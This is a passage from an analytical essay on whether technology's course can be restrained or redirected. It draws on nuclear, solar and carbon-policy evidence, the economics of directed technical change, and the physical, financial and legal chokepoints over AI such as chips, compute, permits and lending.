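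| Nuclear weapons | Overwhelming military power, within years | The state that builds them | A nuclear-armed ally | Fairly easy | Dozens of states | 20 years without a new nuclear state |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain military value | The state, at some risk to itself | Other weapons | Hard | Dozens of states | Since 1972 on paper, but the Soviet Union cheated for about 20 years |
| Human cloning | Small at first, perhaps larger after a generation | Clinics and parents | Other fertility treatments | Hard at first | Many laboratories | 30 years since Dolly |
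| Embryo editing | Small at first, perhaps larger after a generation | Clinics and parents | Choosing among embryos | Hard at first | Many laboratories | 6 years, until 2018 |
| Mirror life | Unclear, and at least a decade away | Perhaps drug companies | Making mirror molecules chemically | Probably hard | Nobody yet | 2 years since the warning |

None of these cases shows everyone giving up a technology that offered a quick, overwhelming advantage its owner could keep. Nuclear weapons offered such an advantage, but several states built them. Challenge trials offered a quick gain, but it would have gone mostly to the public. Grace and Maas have good evidence that societies often refuse useful technologies, but not that they refuse the kind Barnett and colleagues have in mind.

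The lack of a clear counterexample is some evidence for determinism, because the people who compiled these lists were looking for cases of restraint. But it is weak evidence if very few technologies have ever offered such an advantage. If there have been only five, and the world had a one in four chance of forgoing each, there would still be about a 24% chance that it pursued all five.

### Whether any case could refute the claim

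Luke Drago, a co-author of *The Intelligence Curse*, thinks no case could. In *Technocalvinism*, he complains that Barnett and colleagues first claim that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and then narrow the claim to technologies with a decisive advantage.

As with irreplaceable technologies, evidence can count against the narrower claim only if its defenders say beforehand what would be decisive. They might specify a technology that at least five states or companies could build, that each of them expected to raise its output or military strength by a tenth within five years, and that had no close substitute. If none of them built it for twenty years, the claim would be false. The states' and companies' expectations at the time matter more than historians' later calculations, because restraint can itself reduce an advantage, as it did for American nuclear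 power.

Defenders would also have to say whether they mean that someone will develop the technology or that everyone will have to adopt it. Nuclear weapons fit the first claim but contradict the second. The first is enough to worry anyone who thinks a single user could cause a catastrophe with the technology, but the second matters more to a country deciding whether it has to copy its rivals. Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind quickly, which is a stronger claim than the history of nuclear weapons supports.

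### What the comparison implies for AI

Most of the conditions that favoured restraint are weak or absent for AI. Its gains may be large and quick, and AI Impacts expects AI companies to capture them more easily than anyone could have captured the benefits of nuclear power or geoengineering. Maas adds that states have found it easier to drop projects that took a long time, might not pay off and produced nothing profitable along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each improved model while they develop the next.

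A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is training a dangerous model or updating a search engine. Limits on deployment might do less to slow AI than they did to slow reactors, because a laboratory may be able to improve its models without releasing them. Limits on AI might also have to be stricter. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that stops most of them prevents most of the harm, but stopping most dangerous AI systems would not be enough if a single one could endanger the whole world.

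Grace questions whether the incentive to build the most dangerous systems is strong. An AI that would probably kill its makers is worth nothing to them, so they have no economic reason to build it once they understand this. She compares such restraint to people everywhere not eating sand, which requires no treaty because hardly anyone would benefit from eating it. This is a good answer to the idea that competition always forces people to build whatever they can. The argument would not help much if developers disagreed about the danger, since the most optimistic one would still want to go ahead.

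Grace doesn't insist that slowing AI would be wise, but she thinks people worried about AI dismissed the idea too quickly. She counts measures well short of a worldwide ban as slowing AI, such as moving researchers to safer projects or halting one category of work until there is strong evidence that it is safe. She also cites physicists around 1940 who arranged to keep nuclear fission research out of the journals so that it would not help Germany. That secrecy covered only one side in a war, and the same scientists' governments went on to build the bomb. Grace reports a similar objection from Scott Alexander, that slowing AI would mostly hold back the United States and its more careful companies while less careful rivals caught up.

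For now, relatively few organizations can train the most advanced models, which makes restraint easier than it would be with hundreds. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that this may not last. The number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, researchers are publishing ways to train models across scattered computers, and companies are racing to automate AI research. Nobody knows how many chips would make restraint impossible, so governments might pass that point without realizing it.

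## Can policy change which technologies win?

Redirecting invention can be easier than restraining it, because a government may be able to make the technology it prefers more profitable than the alternative. Barnett and colleagues see little scope for this because they think the order of inventions is largely fixed. Bostrom accepts much of their forecast. His *technological completion conjecture* holds that, unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability technology can provide. But he thinks people can still influence the order, which can matter a great deal, as when a vaccine saves far more lives because it exists before the epidemic.

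Economists have studied the direction of invention more than the order in which inventions arrive. Their theory of *directed technical change* explains how prices, market size and policy determine which kinds of technology get invented.

### Why research follows the leader

Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one, such as electricity from wind and from coal. Workers produce both inputs with machines. In each period, every scientist chooses whether to work on clean machines or dirty ones, and a scientist who succeeds improves an existing machine and earns the profit from it for one period. Scientists go where they expect to earn more:

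clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (η_c ÷ η_d) × (p_c ÷ p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c ÷ L_d) × (A_c ÷ A_d)

The subscripts stand for clean and dirty. Here η is the chance that research succeeds, *p* is the price of the input, *L* is the number of workers using the machines, *A* is the quality of the existing technology, and α is machines' share of the cost of making each input.

The lagging input is scarcer, so its price is higher, which attracts scientists to work on it. The leading input usually has more workers, who form a larger market for machines, and a better technology to build on. If buyers can easily switch between the inputs, the leader's advantages outweigh the lagging input's higher price, and research goes to whichever technology is already ahead. This is a form of path dependence, in which early choices raise the cost of later alternatives.

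The *elasticity of substitution*, ε, measures how easily buyers switch. If ε is 3, a 1% fall in the relative price of the clean input increases its use relative to the dirty one by about 3%. When dirty technology starts well ahead and ε is above 1, all the scientists improve dirty machines, and pollution grows until it causes an environmental disaster. A large enough subsidy for clean research brings them over. The government can later withdraw it and still avoid the disaster if:

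ε ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − α)

The clean and dirty inputs must be such close substitutes that, as clean machines improve, buyers switch away from the dirty input faster than economic growth adds to demand for it. If machines account for a third of costs, the threshold for the elasticity of substitution is 1.5.

| Elasticity, if α is one third | Effect of a temporary subsidy for clean research |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | Research stays clean and dirty production stops growing, which prevents disaster if the environment is not too damaged already |
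| Between 1 and 1.5 | Research stays clean, but dirty production keeps growing, so the government has to intervene permanently |
| Below 1 | Research returns to its old pattern, and only an end to economic growth prevents disaster |

For example, if clean technology improves by 2% a year after the switch, dirty production eventually falls by about 2% a year when ε is 3, but keeps growing by about 0.3% a year when ε is 1.25.

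Delay widens the gap between clean and dirty technology, so the subsidy has to be larger and last longer. If ε is 3 and dirty technology is twice as good as clean, the government has to multiply the profits of clean research by roughly 2.5 to attract scientists. If it waits until dirty technology is four times as good, it has to multiply them by more than 6. Closing the smaller gap takes 18 years and closing the larger one takes 35, if clean technology improves by 4% a year while dirty technology stands still. A subsidy that is temporary in the model can therefore have to last through eight or nine elections.

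Acemoglu and colleagues recommend a carbon tax to cut current pollution and a subsidy to redirect research, because a tax doing both jobs would have to be excessively high. In a 2009 version of the paper, they added a second group of countries and found that regulation in the rich North alone might prevent a global disaster if clean and dirty inputs were close enough substitutes. If so, redirecting invention needs much less international agreement than a ban does.

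The result depends on what counts as a close substitute. Wind power can replace coal power easily only if people can store and transport it efficiently, so ε itself depends on inventions such as better batteries. The main model also assumes that improvements in fossil fuel technology do not directly help clean technology. This is reasonable for coal and wind, but less so for some other pairs.

### Do inventors respond?

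The 1973 oil crisis was an early test, because it raised energy prices for reasons unrelated to solar research. Inventors applied for 10 US solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, according to *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003).

In *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (2002), the economist David Popp studied US patents from 1970 to 1994. He measured energy technologies' share of all patent applications so that a general rise in patenting would not distort the result. He also used citations between patents to estimate how useful earlier inventions were to later inventors. A lasting 10% rise in energy prices increased energy patenting by about 3.5% in the long run, and more than half of the response came within five years.

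Patenting in most kinds of energy technology peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since each new invention makes the next improvement harder to find. In his 1999 draft of the same study, he also suggested that some of the first inventions were existing ideas that people took "off the shelf" once high prices made them worthwhile. High prices may therefore do more to determine which existing ideas get developed than to produce new ones.

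In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn tested whether larger markets led to more new drugs in the United States. As the large baby-boom generation aged, the market for middle-aged people's drugs grew relative to that for young people's drugs. New drugs can attract more customers but can't change how many people are 50, so the change in the population's ages must have influenced the drug companies and not the reverse. When a potential market grew by 1%, companies introduced about 4–6% more new drugs for it.

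Governments can also enlarge markets. In 1983 the US Orphan Drug Act offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases. Regulators had approved fewer than ten such drugs in the previous decade and have approved hundreds since, though advances in biology also helped.

### Taxes, permits and cars

The most detailed test of the theory concerns cars. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. It counted patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those on internal combustion engines as dirty.

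Fuel prices differ between countries mainly because of taxes, and carmakers sell in different countries. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had sought patents before 1986. If a company had filed 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American prices counted for two thirds and German prices for one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. This let them compare companies in the same year, when all faced the same world events.

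A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with a 10% larger stock of clean patents also produced about 3% more new clean ones, and those with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents produced almost 6% more new dirty ones. In a simulation with fuel prices fixed at their 2005 level, clean knowledge did not catch up with dirty knowledge until well after 2030. With a permanent 40% rise in fuel prices worldwide, it caught up in 2020.

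The result for clean patents is sensitive to how hybrids are classified. When Aghion and colleagues counted them as improved combustion cars instead of clean ones, the effect fell to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant effect of public research subsidies in their main estimates, which fits poorly with a theory that recommends such subsidies. But there is strong evidence that past research attracts more research of the same kind, which supports the model's case against delay.

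The carbon market that European politicians could agree on had much less effect. Since 2005 the European Union has limited emissions from large power stations and factories, and required their owners to hold a tradable allowance for each tonne they emit. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, used the rules on which plants are covered to isolate the market's effect. The market increased low-carbon patenting among regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patenting. But they found no effect on other companies, so low-carbon patenting across Europe rose by only about 1%. Allowances were often cheap in those years, and most companies that design new equipment are not the ones that burn the fuel.

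A higher natural gas price might do more. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) estimate in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* that if natural gas prices rose by the social cost of carbon (the estimated harm from carbon emissions), clean electricity patents would increase by about a third. They also found that very few inventors patent both clean and dirty energy technologies. A government therefore can't count on coal engineers to start designing solar cells, and may have to wait for new people to enter the field.

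The form of a policy also affects what people invent. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal power stations to remove 90% of the sulphur from their smoke with devices called scrubbers. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because nobody gained by exceeding 90%. Congress then required power companies to hold tradable permits for the sulphur dioxide they emitted. Inventors patented fewer scrubber technologies, but the new ones removed more sulphur, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 scrubbers that removed at least 95%.

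### How solar power became cheap

Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. The US space programme bought these cells for satellites, where price hardly mattered. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government paid for research and bought panels in batches with increasingly strict specifications. Oil became cheap again in the 1980s, and President Ronald Reagan's administration cut the research budget.

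Japan had started its own programme in 1974 and kept it going. From 1994 it subsidized rooftop panels, paying about half the cost at first and gradually reducing the subsidy to nothing. Germany went further in 2000 with a law that made grid companies buy solar electricity for 20 years at a fixed price, initially about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times the market price. Electricity customers paid the difference. By 2012 Germany, a fairly cloudy country, had about a third of the world's solar capacity.

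Chinese companies built factories to supply this demand, with cheap loans and land from state banks and local governments. In 2011, as European governments cut their subsidies, China introduced its own national guaranteed price and became the largest market as well. It now makes more than 80% of the world's panels. Adjusted for inflation, the price of a panel fell from roughly $100 per watt in the mid-1970s to less than $0.40 in 2019, and has fallen further since.

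A *learning curve* describes how cost falls as total production grows:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^*n*

The learning rate for solar panels has been about 20%, so each doubling leaves 80% of the previous cost.

| Doublings of total output | Output compared with the start | Cost remaining | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 times | 51% | 49% |
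| 5 | 32 times | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 11% | 89% |

This pattern gives early buyers unusual influence over cost. When the world has only one gigawatt of panels, a single country can double the total by buying one more. Once the world has 1,000 gigawatts, the same percentage fall in cost requires another 1,000.

### How much of the fall policy can claim

A learning curve does not prove that production caused the fall in cost, because cheaper panels also sell better. Scientific progress unrelated to production could create the same curve. Suppose that output grows by 40% a year and that such progress reduces cost by 10% a year, however many panels people buy. Output then doubles about every two years, so a plot of cost against output will show a learning rate of almost 20%. American nuclear power did not get cheaper as more plants were built, so more production doesn't always reduce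 costs.

Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) avoided this problem by breaking the cost of a panel into factors such as silicon price, cell efficiency and factory size, and working out why each changed. They attributed about 60% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012 to policies that expanded the market, mainly because larger sales paid for private research and bigger factories. Government-funded research also contributed. By this estimate, policy was the main cause of the fall, though the figure depends on how many panels people would have bought without subsidies, which nobody can observe.

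Policy made solar power cheap sooner, even if, as a determinist can argue, it would have become cheap anyway. Panels already had unsubsidized uses in satellites, calculators and remote telephone stations. If those markets had grown by 15% a year, ten doublings would have taken about 50 years. At 40% a year, they took 21. On these assumptions, policy brought the same cheap panel forward by almost three decades, so it arrived before many coal power stations that the world would otherwise have built in the meantime.

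The case is also relevant to Karnofsky's view that past attempts to steer progress have an unimpressive record. The German politicians who wrote the law of 2000 wanted renewable energy to replace fossil fuels, partly to protect the climate, and within 20 years solar power was among the cheapest sources of new electricity. They were much less successful at deciding who would benefit. Q-Cells, a German company that was once the world's largest maker of solar cells, filed for insolvency in 2012.

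### Why fossil fuels persist

Cheap solar power has not yet made fossil fuel use fall. Fossil fuels still provide roughly four fifths of the world's energy, and carbon dioxide emissions from burning them reached another record in 2025.

One reason is that old equipment lasts. If power stations run for 40 years and a fortieth of them come up for replacement each year, half of the dirty ones will still be running 20 years after companies stop building them. Companies are still building them because demand for electricity keeps growing, and much of the new solar power has met that growth rather than replacing old plants.

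Electricity is also only about a fifth of the energy that homes, vehicles and factories use directly. Solar power can replace fossil fuels easily at noon, less easily at midnight and only with great difficulty in a blast furnace or an aircraft. The condition ε ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − α) may therefore hold for some uses of energy but not others. Cheaper batteries make it hold for more of them.

Fossil fuel technology also kept improving, whereas in the model it stops once research turns clean. Hydraulic fracturing made natural gas much cheaper in the United States from about 2008, which helped gas replace coal but also made it harder for renewables to compete. When clean energy reduces demand for a fuel, its price falls, and someone else may burn it. Subsidies can help a clean technology win new customers without eliminating the dirty one, so governments may also need the carbon tax that Acemoglu and colleagues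 recommend.

### Changing the order on purpose

In 2002 Bostrom proposed differential technology development, which aims to have protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Dafoe, developed the idea for research funders and governments in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). They distinguish technologies that make a dangerous technology safer, those that defend society against its effects, and those that replace it.

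Dafoe gave 80,000 Hours an example of each. People could have invented the seatbelt before the car, since it does not require an engine, and had it ready when cars began to spread. They can develop a vaccine before a disease arrives. If wind and solar power had become cheap earlier, they might have replaced fossil fuels before societies came to depend on them.

The seatbelt also shows that inventing a protective technology early may not be enough, because people may not use it. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. Yet in the early 1980s only about one in seven American drivers wore one. Use rose greatly after states made it compulsory.

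Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a variant called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and software provably free of certain flaws. He also wants these defences to work without a central authority that decides who is dangerous, which Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would need.

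Buterin's approach appeals to people who distrust both dangerous technologies and the governments that might suppress them. But defensive technologies can't always be separated from offensive ones. A program that finds flaws in software helps whoever runs it first, and research on how viruses spread can help both vaccine makers and attackers. In 2025 Buterin suggested preparing a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency, a form of restraint that would need a lot of central coordination.

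Dafoe considers differential development very important but has two doubts about whether it is feasible. First, someone has to find two viable technological paths, and others must not already be pursuing the better one. This is hard because anyone who knows the next viable step in a technology could build a very good business on it. Second, that person must foresee where each path leads, including the later inventions it makes possible and their indirect effects. Dafoe also told 80,000 Hours that claims of path dependence are probably overstated, since the path people took often had lower costs or greater benefits from the start.

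These doubts are weaker when a technology is already doing known harm and a working substitute exists. By 2000 people already knew that solar cells could produce electricity and that burning less coal would reduce emissions. The German government only had to predict that large orders would make panels cheaper, and decades of falling prices supported that prediction. The doubts are much stronger for technologies that do not exist yet, where an early choice could do the most good.

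### Drago's reply to determinism

Drago rests much of his case against Barnett and colleagues on renewable energy. He responds to their test of irreplaceable technologies by pointing out that fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, and that people who foresaw the damage supplied money, subsidies and talent until one existed.

This is a good reply, because it shows that policy can create new substitutes, whereas the determinists' test treats the available substitutes as fixed. A list of irreplaceable technologies drawn up in 1975 might have included fossil fuels for most electricity. But the example is better evidence that policy can redirect technology than that it can restrain it. Countries build solar panels today largely because they are cheap, so the example doesn't show that anyone would give up a decisive advantage. Drago also overstates the success when he writes that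 renewables produce close to half of all electricity. They make up nearly half of the world's generating capacity but produce only about a third of its electricity, since solar panels and wind turbines run at full power only part of the time.

Drago's other examples are more mixed. The Moon landings show that a government can bring a technology forward by spending heavily, but the United States was racing a military rival, which fits Dafoe's account of competition. Drago also cites the AI industry. OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors did not expect a return, and he thinks choices like this brought AI forward by decades. Even if he is right, the donors hastened a technology that companies soon had strong reasons to develop, so the example is better evidence that choices affect when a technology arrives than that they affect which technologies win.

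### AI that assists and AI that replaces

Drago wants to do for AI what subsidies did for energy, by making tools that assist workers competitive with systems that do the work alone. He expects a large market for such tools, because people threatened with automation will pay to remain useful. Workers also outnumber the companies that want to automate their jobs, so he thinks makers of these tools could learn faster from their customers. He would support AI that is trained on one person's knowledge and acts in that person's interests, cheap models that small firms can run themselves, and very capable systems with a narrow purpose, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

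He thinks this has to happen soon, because people who lose their incomes can no longer buy the tools. This is the same path dependence as in the clean energy model, but here workers' spending is the market that attracts research.

Clean and dirty energy stay on separate paths largely because a better coal furnace does little for a solar cell. In contrast, research on AI that assists workers can also improve AI that replaces them. A company can sell the same language model as an assistant to a lawyer or as a replacement for the lawyer's junior colleague, and a more reliable model is better at both jobs. Records of how people work with an assistant may even help train the system that replaces them. A subsidy for assistive AI could therefore speed up the systems it was meant to compete with. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold are a better candidate for a separate path, because learning to predict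 protein structures does not make a model better at office work.

Unlike solar power, AI assistance also requires paying a worker. Suppose an employee who earns $40 an hour takes an hour to do a job. With an AI assistant that costs $1, the job takes the employee 15 minutes and costs $11 in total. An AI system that works alone does it for $1. If the results are equally good, the assistant can match that price only by reducing the employee's time almost to zero.

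The employee is still worth paying if they catch mistakes that the AI misses. Suppose each mistake costs $500, and that 5% of jobs contain one when the AI works alone but only 1% do when an employee checks its work. The average job then costs $26 without the employee and $16 with them. Once the AI alone makes mistakes in fewer than 3% of jobs, doing without the employee is cheaper. When Drago wrote in 2025, he could fairly call assistive tools more useful than autonomous ones. AI agents have since become much more reliable, and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

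Policy can move this threshold. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at 25% or more but equipment and software at about 5%, which encourages employers to automate even when it saves little. If lower taxes on wages cut the employee's cost from $10 to $8, the threshold would fall from 3% to 2.6%. If courts instead made the employer pay $5,000 for each mistake rather than $500, it would fall to 1.2%. Both policies would keep people in the work for longer, with liability having the larger effect. But liability would also give AI companies a stronger reason to eliminate the remaining mistakes, which are why the employer still needs the employee.

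## Who holds the physical, financial and legal levers over AI?

Taxes and liability rules influence AI indirectly, through the choices of the people who buy it. A government could also act directly on the machines that AI runs on, or on the few companies that build and pay for them. Haff's rules suggest that this would give nobody much control, because the system has more behaviours than any controller could match. But many researchers who study AI governance think AI, the fastest-moving part of the techno-economic system, is unusually easy to control because it depends on a few kinds of object that very few companies can make.

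### From lithography machines to electricity

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, but most send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML can build. TSMC then joins the silicon to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the chip busy. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI, a shortage of this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on chip production in late 2025.

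These stages are *chokepoints*, meaning that so few actors hold them that whoever controls one controls what follows. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the memory. Chips designed by Nvidia provided over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use in late 2025. Four or five customers provide about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, according to Epoch AI (2026). Of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

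Electricity and land are much less concentrated. A chip draws about 1,000 watts, and the largest AI data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben* (2026) puts the capacity of all data centres at 56 gigawatts in the United States and 24 in China, where companies are building or have announced another 50. Building a new site takes 12–18 months in China and 18–24 in the United States. In Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with 89 data centres built or planned, electricity costs less than half as much as in Beijing.

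Controlling a resource gives leverage over AI only where that resource is scarce. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips, so other countries can slow its AI development by withholding chips. American companies can get the chips but struggle to power them. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. The people who approve power lines and building permits in the United States therefore have more influence over AI than their counterparts in Inner Mongolia.

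### Why computing power can be governed

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the best-known case for using these chokepoints. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power, or *compute*. Anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s when it tried to restrict one used for encryption. Compute is easier to govern for four reasons:

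- It is detectable, because a large AI data centre covers several football fields and needs its own cooling and power supply.
- It is excludable, because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it.
- It is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed.
- Few companies make it, and newcomers would need many years to catch up.

Sastry and colleagues thought governments could use these properties to see who is building what, enforce rules, and allocate compute to projects they want to encourage. For example, cloud companies might report very large training runs, or chips might be designed to keep a risky run from starting unless several parties approve it.

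Compute has largely proved detectable. Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, runs an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its capacity mainly from satellite images. Blurred colours on the cooling fans showed that they were turning, and parked cars suggested that a building had opened. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling units, worked out how much heat they could remove, and inferred how much power the chips used. Epoch AI then checked the result against the site's substation and backup generators.

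Measuring a whole country's compute is harder. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* put China's total at 2.5 to 2.8 million of these. A later estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is higher, at 4.6 million, partly because it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. To learn what a data centre is computing, governments would need reports from its owner, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that customers would lose some privacy as a result.

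### What American chip controls have done

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it loosened them later that year. Since January 2026 it has considered applications to export the more powerful H200, if the Chinese customer accepts certain safeguards and the seller shows that the sale won't cause a shortage for American buyers. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and memory chips to China, and ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine there.

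The controls have greatly reduced how much compute China has. Horinger, one of the country's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents would have made it the world's largest in August 2024, but the record capacity has doubled every seven months since then.

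Huawei cannot make up the difference soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 to Nvidia's 5.9 million, but that Huawei's will provide less than 4% as much computing power because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Even that output depends on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart Huawei's best chip of 2025 found silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

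Chinese companies have found ways around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute at the time. Chinese companies can also legally rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress forecasts that this rented capacity will grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

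The controls have had a much smaller effect on what Chinese models can do. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. The compute used to train leading models has been growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a 16-fold gap represents about 21 months of growth, so Chinese developers seem to have made up more than a year by other means. One is *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers. The comparison is rough, because national totals don't show how much compute any one company puts into its best model. But it suggests that a government can hold most of the chips and still have only a short lead in AI ability.

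The controls also help create a substitute for Nvidia's chips. The theory of directed technical change predicts that inventors will follow the larger market, and the United States has left a very large one to Huawei by keeping Nvidia out of China. Beijing has reinforced this by offering lower taxes and cheaper power to data centres that use Chinese chips. *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, December 2026) reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was already using Huawei's newest chips to handle substantial live traffic for one of its models.

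DeepSeek's example concerns running a model, the task at which Huawei is least disadvantaged. Huawei designed one version of its newest chip for the stage in which a model reads a user's request, partly because that stage can use slower memory. Training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of fast chips working closely together. Huawei's chips are a real substitute for Nvidia's, but Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will stay three to four years behind for the rest of the decade.

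The United States could also give up much of its advantage by choosing to export advanced chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia would profit from such sales, and a future administration may care more about trade than this one does, so the political will to restrict them could weaken.

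### China's own export controls

China also has leverage over AI hardware because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers of chipmaking equipment need. In 2025 it used the threat of rare-earth restrictions in trade negotiations with the United States. On 16 October 2026 it proposed controls on the export of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. Technology already public would be exempt.

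The exemption follows from the problem Sastry and colleagues described. China can stop a company from installing an unpublished model in a foreign data centre, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. To keep Chinese methods at home, the government would have to stop companies from publishing them, and free publication is a large part of why developers abroad use Chinese models. The draft instead promises simpler licences for open-source exports.

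### Permits and power lines

Local governments have more power over AI than their size suggests, because every data centre has to be built somewhere. By May 2026, data centres used 6% of US electricity, and opposition from residents had made large cloud companies withdraw from some sites, according to Open Signal's *Signal Briefing* (2026).

In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre that residents feared would strain supplies of water and power. The developer kept pursuing the project, but on land outside the city and with a cooling design that used less water. A state can do more because it regulates the grid. A 2025 Texas law lets the grid operator make large new users, including data centres, cut their electricity use in an emergency. The law protects other customers from blackouts but does not limit how much computing AI companies do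 the rest of the time.

Delays put AI developers behind their competitors. If a company plans the world's largest data centre but loses seven months to a permit dispute, the finished site will be half the size of the new record holder. Developers therefore have a strong reason to compromise with a town, and an equally strong reason to leave for a more welcoming one. So residents can win cleaner generators or lower bills more easily than they can slow AI, which would require most of the suitable places to refuse at about the same time.

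### Money as a brake that nobody steers

The five largest cloud companies will invest about $800 billion in 2026, more than their combined cash flow from operations, according to IEEE ComSoc's *The AI Infrastructure Build-Out*. They borrow most of the difference, so lenders and shareholders can slow AI by becoming more cautious about funding them.

Investors became more cautious in autumn 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell by 5.5% on 5 November, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip companies' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. Political opposition to data centres can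 thus affect companies' finances before any legislature has voted.

Later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread.

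Higher interest rates alone might not stop many projects. IEEE ComSoc puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, including $5.6 billion for computing equipment. If the owner borrows the whole sum, raising the interest rate from 5% to 8% adds about $250 million a year in interest. But if the equipment has to be replaced after four years, it loses $1.4 billion in value each year, whatever the interest rate. The owner's main worry is whether customers will pay enough to cover that loss. Sudden doubt about revenue, or a refusal to lend at all, would therefore have a much larger effect than higher interest rates.

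A financial crash could slow AI development more than any law yet passed, but it would not steer that development. Investors sell because they expect to lose money, and a safe project can lose money as easily as a dangerous one. Unlike a central bank's committee, they have no common target and cannot decide together when to stop. A crash might even concentrate AI in fewer hands, if the richest companies bought their rivals' data centres cheaply. The Bank of England issued its warning to protect the financial system, not to influence what AI companies build.

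### A company that holds back

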